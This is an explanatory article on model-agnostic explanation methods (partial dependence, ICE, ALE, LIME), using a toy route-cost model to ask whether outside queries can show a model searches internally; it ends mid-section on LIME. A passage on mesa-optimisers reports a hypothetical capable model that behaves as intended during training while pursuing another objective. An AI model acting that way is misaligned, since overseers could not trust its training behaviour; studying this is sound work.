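# Model-agnostic explanation methods (LIME, partial dependence, ICE, ALE) and whether they can reveal optimisation inside a model

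## A model as a function and as a program

Model-agnostic explanation methods describe what a trained machine-learning model does by running it on chosen inputs and recording how its outputs change. Data scientists use them on models too complicated to read, such as a neural network that scores loan applications or a forest of several thousand decision trees. Four of the best known are partial dependence, individual conditional expectation (ICE), accumulated local effects (ALE) and local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME). The first three draw curves of a model's output against one input feature, and LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs around a single case. None of the four uses the model's internal workings, so they would work just as well on any other system that turns the same inputs into outputs, including a person following written rules.

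AI safety researchers want to know whether a trained model searches through options for the one that scores best on some objective, or reaches its answers in another way. Whether a method that doesn't examine the model's internals could answer this depends on the distinction between a function and a program.

### One function, many programs

In mathematics, a function pairs each input with an output. If two functions give the same output for every input, they are the same function, however you calculate it. A program is a series of steps that leads from the input to the output. Adding a number to itself and multiplying it by two are different programs that compute the same function.

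A trained model can be described as a function, meaning the output it returns for each possible input, or as a program, meaning the arithmetic that computes those outputs. This arithmetic uses the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and produces activations (intermediate values). The weights and activations together make up the model's internals.

A very small model is enough to show the difference. Two routes lead to the same place. The inputs a and b are their costs, each a whole number from 1 to 4, and the output is the lower of the two, min(a, b). There are only 16 possible inputs, so the entire function fits in a small grid:

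| | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a = 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| a = 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Here are three programs that compute it.

- Program 1 lists the two routes, scores each by its cost, and keeps the cheapest.
- Program 2 stores the 16 answers in the grid and looks up the one it needs. It is a lookup table and computes nothing else.
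- Program 3 evaluates the formula (a + b − |a − b|)/2.

When a = 3 and b = 2, Program 1 scores the routes at 3 and 2 and returns 2. Program 2 reads the 2 in the third row and second column. Program 3 computes (3 + 2 − 1)/2, which is also 2. The formula works for every pair because |a − b| is the gap between the larger number and the smaller one. Subtracting that gap from the sum leaves twice the smaller number, and halving the result gives the answer.

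Training produces a neural network's program, which may differ from the one a person would guess from the outputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) gives a visual example. Its networks take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's whole function. One picture is of a skull. In an orderly network, the internal representations also show the skull's symmetry. Conventionally trained networks usually have two unrelated but entangled pathways for the two sides, which becomes apparent when someone changes the weights slightly and watches the picture deform. Kumar and colleagues offer these pictures as a metaphor for the whole behaviour of a large model, and they hypothesise that large models are fractured in the same way. The skull illustrates that hypothesis but hardly confirms it. It does show that networks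 with quite different internal workings can produce much the same picture. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states more generally that internal representations fall into classes whose members can be exchanged without changing the outputs.

### Explaining a model from outside

Some models need no separate explanation, in principle. A person can read a short decision tree from top to bottom and see how it reached its answer. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, calls this interpretability by design and contrasts it with post-hoc interpretability, in which someone applies a separate method after training to explain the model's outputs.

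A post-hoc explanation of a model need not describe how the model works. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton separates transparency, which concerns the mechanism, from post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else one can learn from the model. He compares this to how people explain themselves. We accept the reasons people give for their decisions although we cannot inspect their brains, and the process that explains a decision may differ from the one that made it.

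A post-hoc method explains a model after it has been trained, and it may look inside the model to do so. For example, a researcher might take a trained network and find the images to which one of its neurons responds most strongly. Molnar calls such methods model-specific. A model-agnostic method, in his usage, ignores the contents of the model and analyses only how the output changes with the inputs. He describes four steps: sample some data, intervene on it, get the model's predictions for the altered data, and aggregate the results. For the route model, this might mean taking a few pairs of costs, raising a by one in each, running the model again and averaging the changes in its output.

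Model-agnostic methods require only query access, the ability to run a model on chosen inputs and see the outputs. A customer who uses a model through a company's website has only query access, but many people who use these methods could also look inside the model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) considers only open models, which are hard to understand because they are complex, not because they are secret. "Black box" can therefore mean either a model that its owner keeps closed or one that is open but too complicated to follow. The difference matters a good deal to the user, but it does not affect what a model-agnostic method can find out, since the method uses only queries in both cases.

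*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes two ways to use queries to a black-box model. One can perturb the inputs and see how the model reacts, train an interpretable model on the black box's predictions, or do both. A surrogate model is a simple model trained in this way to imitate a complex one, either everywhere or only near one input. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* describes LIME as a method that builds a second, simpler model to explain the first.

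A surrogate has its own workings, which are easiest to mistake for those of the model it imitates when the surrogate is itself a program. In *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*, Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016) proposed explaining a model's behaviour near an input with a short program, which their prototype finds by simulated annealing (a random search that gradually becomes less random). They liken this to decompiling the model, but their method works from the model's outputs, whereas an ordinary decompiler works from machine code. Given the route model, this method might well return "if a is less than b, return a; otherwise return b". That program would be correct for all 16 inputs, even though none of the three actually runs it.

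Ribeiro and colleagues say the main advantage of the approach is that it ignores the model's mechanism. A company can replace its random forest with a neural network and keep the same style of explanation, so its staff need no retraining. A designer choosing between two very different models can compare them in the same terms. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that explanations of single cases may be inconsistent with one another, because a flexible model can use a feature differently depending on the other features. They add that in some domains an exact explanation may be legally or ethically required, which would rule out a black box.

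The term "model-agnostic" has two meanings. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) calls a method agnostic if it can explain any type of black box, which concerns how widely the method applies. Molnar's definition concerns what the method looks at. In an online discussion among alignment researchers, one commenter asked people to stop treating the two as equivalent. He argued that a method could read a model's internals and still carry over to new architectures, and he expected alignment to need precisely such methods. Another replied that anyone who looks inside relies on some particular structure being there, and so is no longer agnostic about the model. The first commenter seems right, since a method can rely on structure that a great many models share. Partial dependence, ICE, ALE and LIME are agnostic in both senses. Any limit on them that follows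 from not looking inside the model is a limit on black-box methods, and would not apply to a method that reads internals and works across architectures.

### What makes a program an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the standard definition of an optimiser used in AI safety. A system is an optimiser if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or similar for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Hubinger et al. add that whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it physically carries out, not on its input-output behaviour.

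On this definition, Program 1 is a tiny optimiser, because it has a space of two routes, an explicit score, and a step that keeps the best route. Programs 2 and 3 are not optimisers. Program 3 is slightly less clear-cut than it looks, because a computer may well work out |a − b| by checking which number is larger, but the program never lists the routes as options or scores them.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no search. Its designer searched among possible objects that might hold water in, so the cap is a product of optimisation but does none itself. Hubinger and colleagues say the same of neural networks that classify images. Training optimises these networks for low error, but in general they do not perform any optimisation of their own. Program 2 could easily have a similar history. Someone might run Program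 1 once on each of the 16 pairs and write down the results in a table. Every entry would then be the result of a search, although Program 2 would not perform one itself.

The bottle cap example came from an earlier post by Daniel Filan, *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits Abram Demski with the idea. Filan argues against definitions on which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or behaved at random. A bottle cap meets such definitions, and Filan thinks it should not. Since a cap might seem too simple to count, being fully described as a "rigid object of a certain shape", he adds the example of his own liver. His liver is complicated, and his bank balance is far higher than it would be without it, because he would earn nothing, but it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

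Filan also had a practical reason for wanting a definition that refers to the internals. He hoped people could read an algorithm's source code and determine whether it was an optimiser before running it, since part of the purpose is to avoid running dangerous ones. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition. Hubinger and colleagues' definition is easy to apply to Program 1, where the list and the score are visible in the code. It is much harder to apply to a few billion weights, where it is unclear what would count as representing an objective "explicitly". On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Hubinger called this definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned alternatives, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which starts from how well one can predict a system by treating it as having goals.

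### Mesa-optimisers, and why anyone wants to find one

Training itself searches through possible settings of a model's weights and favours those that do well on a training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser. If the model it produces is also an optimiser, they call that model a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* being Greek for "below", as opposed to *meta*), and the objective of its own search is its mesa-objective. The term refers to the whole network and the algorithm it runs, and they warn against picturing a little agent inside it. Program 1 is just an optimiser if a programmer wrote it, but if training had produced it, it would be a mesa-optimiser whose mesa-objective is low cost.

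Nobody specifies the mesa-objective. Training only selects for models that score well on the training data, and several objectives may do equally well there. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same moves, and training scores can't distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. This is worse than an ordinary failure, because a model that breaks down in a new situation does something useless, whereas a mesa-optimiser with the wrong objective may still be good at achieving it. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a more extreme case, in which a capable model behaves during training as if it had the intended objective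 although it has another. Good behaviour in training would then be poor evidence about what the model will do later. In 2019, they thought that systems at the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and that the conditions under which training produces one were very poorly understood.

A system's behaviour does not show whether it contains an objective. Hubinger and colleagues define a behavioural objective as the one a system *appears* to optimise, or more exactly the one that a perfect method for inferring goals from behaviour would recover. Everything has a behavioural objective in this sense. A bottle cap's can be to behave like a bottle cap, which it achieves perfectly whatever happens. Hubinger and colleagues expect a real optimiser's behaviour to look more like a coherent attempt to move the world in some direction, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or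 sufficient for that. Program 2's answers fit the objective "low cost" as perfectly as Program 1's do, even though Program 2 contains no objective.

The route model is easier to test than a real system because it has only 16 inputs. An investigator can try every input as often as she likes, so there is no untested input on which the three programs might give different answers. Could any explanation method applied to those answers tell her which program searches?

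## Curves of a feature's effect: partial dependence, ICE and ALE

The three route programs return the same 16 answers, so a curve that depends only on those answers cannot show which program searches. It can show how the output changes with each cost, which is what data scientists usually want from these methods. Partial dependence, ICE and ALE all change one feature, leave the others alone and run the model again. They differ in which data points they use and how they average the results. These differences hardly matter on some data sets, but on others one method gives a nearly flat curve and another a steep one for the same model.

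### Partial dependence

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, proposed building an accurate model by adding up many small decision trees. He introduced partial dependence as one of the tools for interpreting such a model, but it works on any model that returns a number.

Let f be the model, and suppose there are n data points. For data point i, write cᵢ for its values of every feature except the one of interest. The partial dependence (PD) at the value x is

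PD(x) = [f(x, c₁) + f(x, c₂) + … + f(x, cₙ)] / n

To compute a feature's partial dependence at a value x, one sets the feature to x in every row of the data set, runs the model on all n rows and averages the outputs. Repeating this for other values of x gives the curve. The average estimates the expected output when the feature equals x and the other features vary as they do in the population, regardless of which values usually accompany x. A curve over K values takes K × n model queries, and a surface for two features over a K × K grid takes K² × n.

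If the data for the route model are all 16 pairs of costs, we find PD at a = 2 by setting a to 2 in every pair and averaging the outputs. The output is 1 when b = 1 and 2 when b is 2, 3 or 4, so the average is 1.75. The curve for a = 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.5. It flattens as a rises because b is more often the lower cost, and in those cases raising a further doesn't change the output.

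*Partial dependence plots*, a page in the documentation for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes a shortcut for decision trees that goes through the trees for each value of x. Where a tree splits on the chosen feature, the method follows the matching branch. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training samples that went down it. The method is not model-agnostic, because it uses the trees' structure, but its curve still only summarises how the output varies with the feature.

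### One curve for each data point

An average can be flat even when everything that goes into it slopes. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, demonstrated this with simulated data. They drew three features at random between −1 and 1 and generated the outcome from this rule, plus some noise:

y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂, with a further 10x₂ added if x₃ ≥ 0

Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 data points in which raising x₂ by one lowers y by 5 when x₃ is negative and raises y by 5 otherwise. Each case covers about half the data. They fitted a boosted tree model and drew the PD curve for x₂. The curve was nearly flat, which would suggest that x₂ has little effect on the prediction, although x₂ matters far more than x₁.

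Their remedy was to leave out the averaging. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve uses the other features of a single data point:

ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, cᵢ)

Each data point has one such curve, and the PD curve is the mean of them all. In the simulated example, the ICE plot shows one group of rising lines and another of falling lines. The ICE plot needs no queries beyond those for PD, because PD already uses all of these outputs to compute its averages. The published algorithm evaluates each curve at every observed value of the feature, which takes n × n queries. A grid of K values reduces this to K × n.

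The ICE curves of the route model are simply the columns of its grid of answers:

| Curve | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE, b = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ICE, b = 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ICE, b = 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| ICE, b = 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| PD (their mean) | 1 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.5 |

If the other route costs 1, the cost of route a has no effect on the output, but if the other route costs 4, every increase in a raises the output by the same amount. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The PD curve shows the average over travellers, and none of the four ICE curves has its gentle bend.

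In real data the ICE curves usually start at different heights, and it is hard to compare the slopes of several hundred lines at different levels. The centred version subtracts each curve's own value at some reference point x*, so that all the curves meet there:

centred ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, cᵢ) − f(x*, cᵢ)

Goldstein and colleagues recommend the lowest or highest observed value for x*. They tried this on a random forest that predicts house prices in districts of Boston. The PD curve for the average age of a district's homes falls only slightly, but the centred curves spread out in both directions, eventually differing by about 14% of the range of prices. They coloured the curves by the number of rooms per home and found that the predicted price tends to rise with age where homes are large and fall where they are small.

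The derivative version plots the slope of each curve instead of its height. If the chosen feature x doesn't interact with the others, the model has the form g(x) + h(c), so the slope is g′(x) for every data point and the derivative curves coincide. If the curves spread apart, there is an interaction. Goldstein and colleagues also plot the standard deviation of the slopes, which shows where along the feature's range the interaction occurs. In the simulated example, the slopes differ between curves only when x₃ is between about −0.025 and 0.025, where the model switches from one regime to the other. For the route model, we can count steps instead of computing slopes. Raising a from 1 to 2 changes the output for three of the four values of b, raising it from 2 to 3 does so for two, and raising it from 3 to 4 does so for one.

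A flat average can hide important differences between individuals. Goldstein and colleagues modelled a clinical trial in which 156 people with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The PD curve for treatment was flat, but the model predicted that switching from therapy to the drug would change individual patients' depression scores by anything from −3 to +3 points, a highly clinically significant range. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

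An interaction in a fitted model might be an accident of fitting. Goldstein and colleagues propose a test in the style of a police line-up. They build artificial data sets in which the feature doesn't interact with anything, train the same kind of model on each, and hide the real plot among 19 plots from these models. If a viewer can pick out the real one, the interaction is significant at the 5% level. The real plot was easy to find for the depression trial. A similar test on a model of wine ratings gave only modest evidence that the effect of acidity depends on the wine's other properties. Someone who only wants to know what the model does can skip the test, since the model uses the interaction either way.

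*VINE* (2019), a paper on displaying interactions, notes that the lines in an ICE plot overlap when there are many data points, which can hide the interesting ones. It adds that ICE shares the other weaknesses of partial dependence. The most serious of these concerns the inputs on which both methods run the model.

### Combinations that never occur

To compute PD, one overwrites a feature in every row, and the altered row may be unlike anything in the data. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a six-year-old child who is 193 cm tall. Molnar objects that such a combination is unlikely or impossible, so a prediction for it is of little interest. Grömping considers a second objection more important. If the training data contained nothing similar to a row, the data didn't constrain a flexible model's predictions there,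 so the model may return almost anything, even when the combination makes perfect sense.

Suppose the two routes always cost the same, perhaps because both depend on the price of fuel. The data now contain only the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The PD curve of a doesn't change, because each value of b still occurs equally often and the formula still combines every a with every b. It therefore averages over all 16 pairs, 12 of which never occur. This isn't a problem here, because the route model gives the right answer for every pair. But if a model were trained only on the four matched pairs, "return a", "return b" and "return the lower one" would all fit perfectly. Its PD curve would then depend largely on its predictions for the other 12 pairs, which the training data don't constrain.

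Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, tested how far correlated features can distort a PD curve, using an example where the true effect was known. He placed 200 data points close to the line x₂ = x₁ and set the outcome to exactly x₁ + x₂², so the true effect of x₁ is a straight line. He then fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves, about the best size according to cross-validation. The PD curve for x₁ was much too high at small values of x₁, because computing it there combines small values of x₁ with large values of x₂. There were no data points in that region, and the tree's predictions there were far too high.

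He repeated the exercise 50 times with neural networks, new data and some noise. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, but many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be of much use.

Good accuracy on the training data therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions across the full range of the features. Grömping found the same with random forests, in a simulation with two features whose correlation was −0.9. Two forests with different settings each explained 95.3% of the variation in the training data, so she could not have used that data to choose between them. She then compared their predictions with the true values on a grid that covered the full range of both features. The mean squared error was 336 for one forest and 133 for the other, compared with 0.044 for a linear model of the correct form.

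ICE plots can at least reveal the problem. If one marks each curve at the data point's own value of the feature, the stretches far from any mark are extrapolations. Goldstein and colleagues did this for a neural network that rates white wines. For wines with little alcohol, the predicted rating falls and then rises as pH increases, but the data has no low-alcohol wines in the range where it rises. They think the model probably carried over the upward trend from wines with more alcohol.

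The value of such stretches depends on the purpose. An economist who uses the model to learn about wine should ignore them. But they are useful to someone who wants to know what the model will do with an unfamiliar input, because they show its output even when the input describes an unrealistic wine. Goldstein and colleagues suggest drawing ICE curves from random inputs to explore parts of the input space that the data do not cover.

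### Accumulated local effects

The most obvious way to avoid strange combinations is to average the outputs only over data points with a value close to x. Apley calls the result a marginal plot, or M plot. For the four matched pairs it gives 1, 2, 3, 4, because the only traveller with a = 3 also has b = 3. Every pair is real, but because b rises with a, the curve mixes their effects. In the example of x₁ + x₂², the M plot for x₁ includes the average of x₂² near each value of x₁, so it is not a straight line. Statisticians call the same mistake in regression omitted-variable bias.

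Apley proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) as a way to evaluate the model near the data while separating the effects of different features. Apley and Zhu (2020) published the final version of the paper under the same title.

1. Divide the feature's range into K bins with edges z₀, z₁, …, z_K. Apley puts the edges at quantiles, so that each bin holds about the same number of data points.
2. For every data point in bin k, run the model twice, once with the feature at the upper edge of the bin and once with it at the lower edge. Leave the other features as they are, and subtract.
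3. Average these differences within the bin. Call the average Dₖ.
4. Add up the averages from left to right. The uncentred ALE at zₖ is D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₖ.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

In symbols, where the sum runs over the nₖ data points in bin k,

Dₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ [f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ)]

Taking the difference for a single data point separates the effects. In the example x₁ + x₂², the x₂² term is the same in both outputs and cancels, leaving zₖ − zₖ₋₁, so the accumulated curve is the correct straight line. The theoretical version uses derivatives instead of differences, averaging the slope of f with respect to x over data points at each value z and integrating from the bottom of the range up to x. Apley's procedure for real data always uses differences, so it also works on tree models, which have no useful derivatives.

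For the route model, we can use the bins [1, 2], (2, 3] and (3, 4]. (Apley starts his first bin just below the smallest observation, but the route model has no costs below 1, so this one includes 1.) If the data are all 16 pairs, the first bin contains the eight in which a is 1 or 2. Raising a from 1 to 2 adds nothing when b = 1 and adds 1 otherwise, so the average increase is D₁ = 0.75. Similarly, D₂ = 0.5 and D₃ = 0.25. The uncentred curve is therefore 0, 0.75, 1.25, 1.5, and we centre it by subtracting 0.875 from each value. The result is the PD curve shifted downwards. The two curves have the same shape because a and b are independent in these data, so every bin contains the same mixture of values of b as the whole data set.

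Now use only the matched pairs. The first bin contains (1, 1) and (2, 2). Raising a from 1 to 2 adds 0 when b = 1 and 1 when b = 2, so D₁ = 0.5. The second bin contains only (3, 3), where raising a from 2 to 3 adds 1, and the third contains only (4, 4), where raising a from 3 to 4 also adds 1. The model is the same as before, but the ALE curve is considerably steeper:

| Curve for a | Data | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 4 |
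|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | all 16 pairs | 1 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| ALE, uncentred | all 16 pairs | 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| PD | only a = b | 1 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| M plot | only a = b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| ALE, uncentred | only a = b | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With the matched data, these curves measure different things. The PD curve gives the average cheapest cost if someone set the cost of route a without regard to the cost of route b. The M plot gives the expected output given the value of a, and part of its rise is due to b. The ALE curve adds up the effects of small changes in a, each measured on travellers whose value of a is already close to the values being compared.

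An ALE curve should be read as the average change within each narrow bin, with the accumulation as a convenient way of joining these changes together. In a set of slides on the method, Apley and Zhu say it is wrong to read the curve as the effect of moving the feature across its whole range while the other features stay fixed. In the matched pairs example, moving a from 1 to 4 for each of the four travellers raises the output by 0, 1, 2 and 3, an average of 1.5. The ALE curve rises by 2.5 because each of its steps comes from different travellers.

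ALE still queries some unfamiliar inputs. For the matched pairs it requires eight queries, and four of these, such as (2, 3), never occur in the data, though they are close to pairs that do. The width of the bins determines how close they are, and it also changes the curve. With a single bin from 1 to 4, the ALE curve rises by 1.5 in total, as much as the PD curve, because every data point then counts towards the whole range. With the two bins [1, 2] and (2, 4] it rises by 2, and with three bins by 2.5. In this example, the curve also depends on which edge each bin includes. If each bin includes its lower edge instead of its upper edge, so that the bins are [1, 2), [2, 3) and [3, 4], the curve is 0, 0, 0, 0.5. The traveller with costs (2, 2) then contributes the step from 2 to 3, which makes no difference to her, instead of the step from 1 to 2, which makes a difference.

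This is an extreme case, since every data point lies both on the edge of a bin and exactly where the cheaper route changes. With plenty of data spread smoothly over the range, which bin each edge belongs to should matter much less. Bin width would still matter, because wide bins bring back some of the extrapolation that ALE is supposed to avoid, and narrow bins contain few data points, so their averages are noisy.

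An ALE curve takes 2n queries, two per data point, however many bins it uses, whereas a PD curve takes K × n. Apley timed both methods on a boosted tree model that predicts income from census data on 30,162 people. A PD surface for two features took about 35 minutes on a laptop with a coarse grid of 20 values per feature, while the ALE version took 15 seconds with 50 per feature. The curves were nearly identical, so the only gain here was speed. In their slides, Apley and Zhu describe a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals in Washington. Its PD and ALE curves for how warm the weather feels are very different, and they say the ALE curve seems to make more sense. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, where the true effect was known.

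### Effects of two features together

An ALE curve for one feature is still an average, so it can hide an interaction as completely as a PD curve can. In the bicycle model, whether a day is a working day has the second-largest total effect on the predictions but the smallest effect on its own. Its influence depends heavily on the hour, probably because commuters cycle at different times from everyone else.

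The second-order form of ALE isolates such interactions. For two features, one divides the plane into K² cells and runs the model at the four corners of the cell that contains each data point. Writing u and l for the upper and lower edges of the cell, and leaving out the other features, the quantity of interest is a difference between differences:

[f(u₁, u₂) − f(l₁, u₂)] − [f(u₁, l₂) − f(l₁, l₂)]

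The first bracket is the effect of raising feature 1 when feature 2 is at its upper edge, and the second is the same effect when feature 2 is at its lower edge. If the two features do not interact, the brackets are equal and their difference is zero. ALE averages this difference within each cell, accumulates the averages in both directions, and then subtracts each feature's individual effect and a constant. This takes 4n queries, compared with K² × n for the corresponding PD surface.

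In the route model, the difference is 1 in the three cells along the diagonal, where the cheaper route changes, and 0 in the other six. After the subtraction, with all 16 pairs as data, the interaction effect is 0.875 at (1, 1) and −0.625 at (4, 1). When b = 1, raising a from 1 to 4 doesn't change the output, because the interaction effect falls by 1.5 and the main effect of a rises by 1.5. The interaction effect therefore can't be read on its own as the change in output.

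Apley warns about this in the income model. For 75-year-olds, the interaction effect falls by about 0.5 when weekly hours go from 35 to 80. With the main effect of hours added, the predicted log-odds of a high income still rise by about 0.6, which is less than the rise for younger people. He defines effects of three or more features in the same way but does not expect people to plot them, because they are hard to interpret.

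### Whether ALE repairs partial dependence

If a fitted model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, PD and ALE both recover each function up to a constant, even when the features are correlated. The dispute is about models in which correlated features also interact.

Apley considers the model f = x₁x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. The PD curve for x₁ is zero everywhere because the average of x₂ is zero. ALE instead uses the model's slope with respect to x₁, which is x₂, and the average of x₂ among data points with x₁ = z is ρz. Accumulating ρz and centring the result gives the parabola ρ(x₁² − 1)/2. (Apley's 2016 text omits the division by two, which does not affect the argument.) He suggests that the parabola may be more informative than a flat line because, when ρ is large and positive, the model slopes downwards at low x₁ and upwards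 at high x₁ for most of the data. But he calls the debate over the two curves largely academic, since nobody should read main effects on their own when there are strong interactions.

Grömping thinks it matters, because analysts usually look at main effects first. Her test case is a linear model with an interaction:

f = 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂

The average of x₁ is 10, so the PD curve for x₂ is a straight line with slope −0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 0.5, whatever the correlation between the features. When the features are uncorrelated, the ALE curve has the same slope. With a correlation of −0.9, the slope of the ALE curve falls from 0.86 at x₂ = 40 to 0.14 at x₂ = 60. With a correlation of +0.9, it rises from 0.14 to 0.86 over the same range. The model is identical in all three cases and is a straight line in x₂ for any fixed x₁, so the bend in the ALE curve comes from the data.

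She concludes that ALE curves include part of the interaction because the features are correlated, much as M plots include the effects of other features. Apley argues in defence of ALE that one shouldn't expect a main effect to exclude interactions, but she thinks this argument would excuse M plots equally well. For models that extrapolate reliably, she considers PD the only conceptually convincing choice.

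Most people use these plots on models that do not extrapolate reliably, and her own results for such models are less favourable to PD. For the less accurate of her two forests, the PD curve was almost flat, while the ALE curve rose through the middle of the range at roughly the rate of the true model but declined slightly at both ends. She still says she is not confident that ALE curves always estimate something reasonable.

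*Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (Okoli, 2023) makes a stronger claim for ALE, that interactions among variables do not affect its values. This can't be true of the curves for single features, because Apley's parabola and Grömping's changing slopes both exist only because of an interaction. The ALE effects of all orders do add up exactly to the model, and the second-order effects contain no main effects, as ALE measures them. That is useful, but it does not make the main-effect curve independent of the rest of the model.

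Grömping seems right that ALE measures something different from PD rather than correcting it, which is how it avoids most of the extrapolation. An official who plans to raise only the toll on route *a* needs the PD curve, provided that the model is reliable for costs that have never occurred together. The ALE curve is more useful for finding out how sensitive the model is to *a* in the cases it usually handles. When the two curves differ a lot, the features are probably correlated, and either the model extrapolates badly or the features interact. Examining the interactions directly would then be better than arguing about which average to use.

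### Separate curves for parts of the data

Grömping proposes a stratified PD plot, which is a compromise between ICE and PD. It divides the data into groups by the value of a second feature and averages the ICE curves within each group. Each curve covers only the range that occurs in its group, which removes much of the extrapolation. For the route model with all 16 pairs, the curve for a is 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 when b is 1 or 2, and 1, 2, 3, 3.5 when b is 3 or 4. These two curves are enough to show that a matters much more when b is high.

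She applied this to a random forest that predicts the fuel economy of 392 cars. Predicted miles per gallon fall as engine size increases, steeply among the fifth of cars with the least horsepower and hardly at all among the fifth with the most. Someone has to choose the second feature and the groups, so the method will miss an interaction with a feature that nobody thought of.

Other variants adjust ALE itself, such as RHALE, which Gkolemis and colleagues published in 2023 and Okoli describes. Setting bin edges at quantiles ignores how much the data points within a bin differ, so the bin's average may represent few of them. RHALE therefore takes into account the standard deviation within each possible bin when setting the edges. A companion method, DALE, is meant to handle large numbers of features and small samples better.

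Okoli's own contribution concerns how far one can trust a curve calculated from limited data. The usual technique is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data with replacement, recalculates the curve for each and measures how much it varies. ALE's bins depend on the data and shift with every new sample, so the curves can't be averaged bin by bin. Okoli's software therefore takes the bins from the full data set and keeps them fixed. For small data sets, which he suggests include most with fewer than 2,000 rows, he recommends bootstrapping the model as well as the data. Resampling the data alone keeps the same model, so it would miss the possibility that a slightly different sample would have produced a different one.

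### What the curves can hide from an auditor

People also use these plots to check whether a model treats groups fairly, though they may only be able to query the model. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, argue that PD and ICE plots can easily mislead such auditors. They illustrate this with a simulated hiring system and 2,000 job seekers. Age and gender both affect experience, and experience improves the chance of an interview. The chance also rises with age for one gender and falls with age for the other. Only 23% of one gender apply, compared with 63% of the other, so the training data misrepresent the population.

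A PD curve averages over whatever data set the auditor has, so a biased sample may give a reassuring curve. Hansen and Loftus compare a model trained on the applicants with one trained on all the job seekers to show how much depends on who applied. An audit on data like the training data also doesn't show how the model would behave on a different population.

The choice of features causes other problems. One of their models uses only experience as an input, so it has no PD curve for gender, although experience may act as a proxy for gender. Even when a model uses gender, averaging over the other features can hide discrimination that operates through them.

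Interactions cause the same problem here as in Goldstein and colleagues' simulated example. If being older helps applicants of one gender and hurts those of the other, a single PD curve for age averages the two and may show little effect. Hansen and Loftus therefore recommend looking at combinations of attributes, and say that ICE plots help somewhat.

Hansen and Loftus conclude that their examples call into question the use of any model-agnostic explanation method in a black-box audit. The examples are a good reason not to rely on a single PD curve, but they don't quite support the broader conclusion. An auditor can often find an interaction by making more queries and drawing separate curves for men and women. If she knows the gender of the people in her data, she can compare the model's outputs between groups even when gender isn't an input. As remedies, Hansen and Loftus propose examining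 where the data came from and what causes what in the real world. Access to the model's weights wouldn't provide this information. For example, an auditor would still need another source to find out which people never applied.

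## LIME and other local surrogate models

Partial dependence, ICE and ALE show how a model's output changes as one or two features vary. But when a model refuses someone a loan, she wants to know which of her details led to the refusal. LIME answers such questions by fitting a simple formula to the model's outputs on inputs similar to the case being explained. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They required the formula to be accurate only near that input, because a simple formula can rarely describe the whole of a complex model.

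### How LIME builds an explanation

Let f be the model, x the input to explain and g a candidate surrogate. LIME chooses the g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The first term measures how badly g imitates f near x, and the second is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues mostly use linear surrogates, with

L = Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²  and  πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z is an altered copy of the input, and D is its distance from the original. The weight πₓ falls as that distance grows, and the kernel width σ controls how fast it falls. The surrogate's only input is z′, a list of ones and zeros marking which parts of the original remain in the copy. The penalty Ω is zero if the surrogate uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, which keeps the surrogate simple enough for a person to understand.

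The procedure has five steps.

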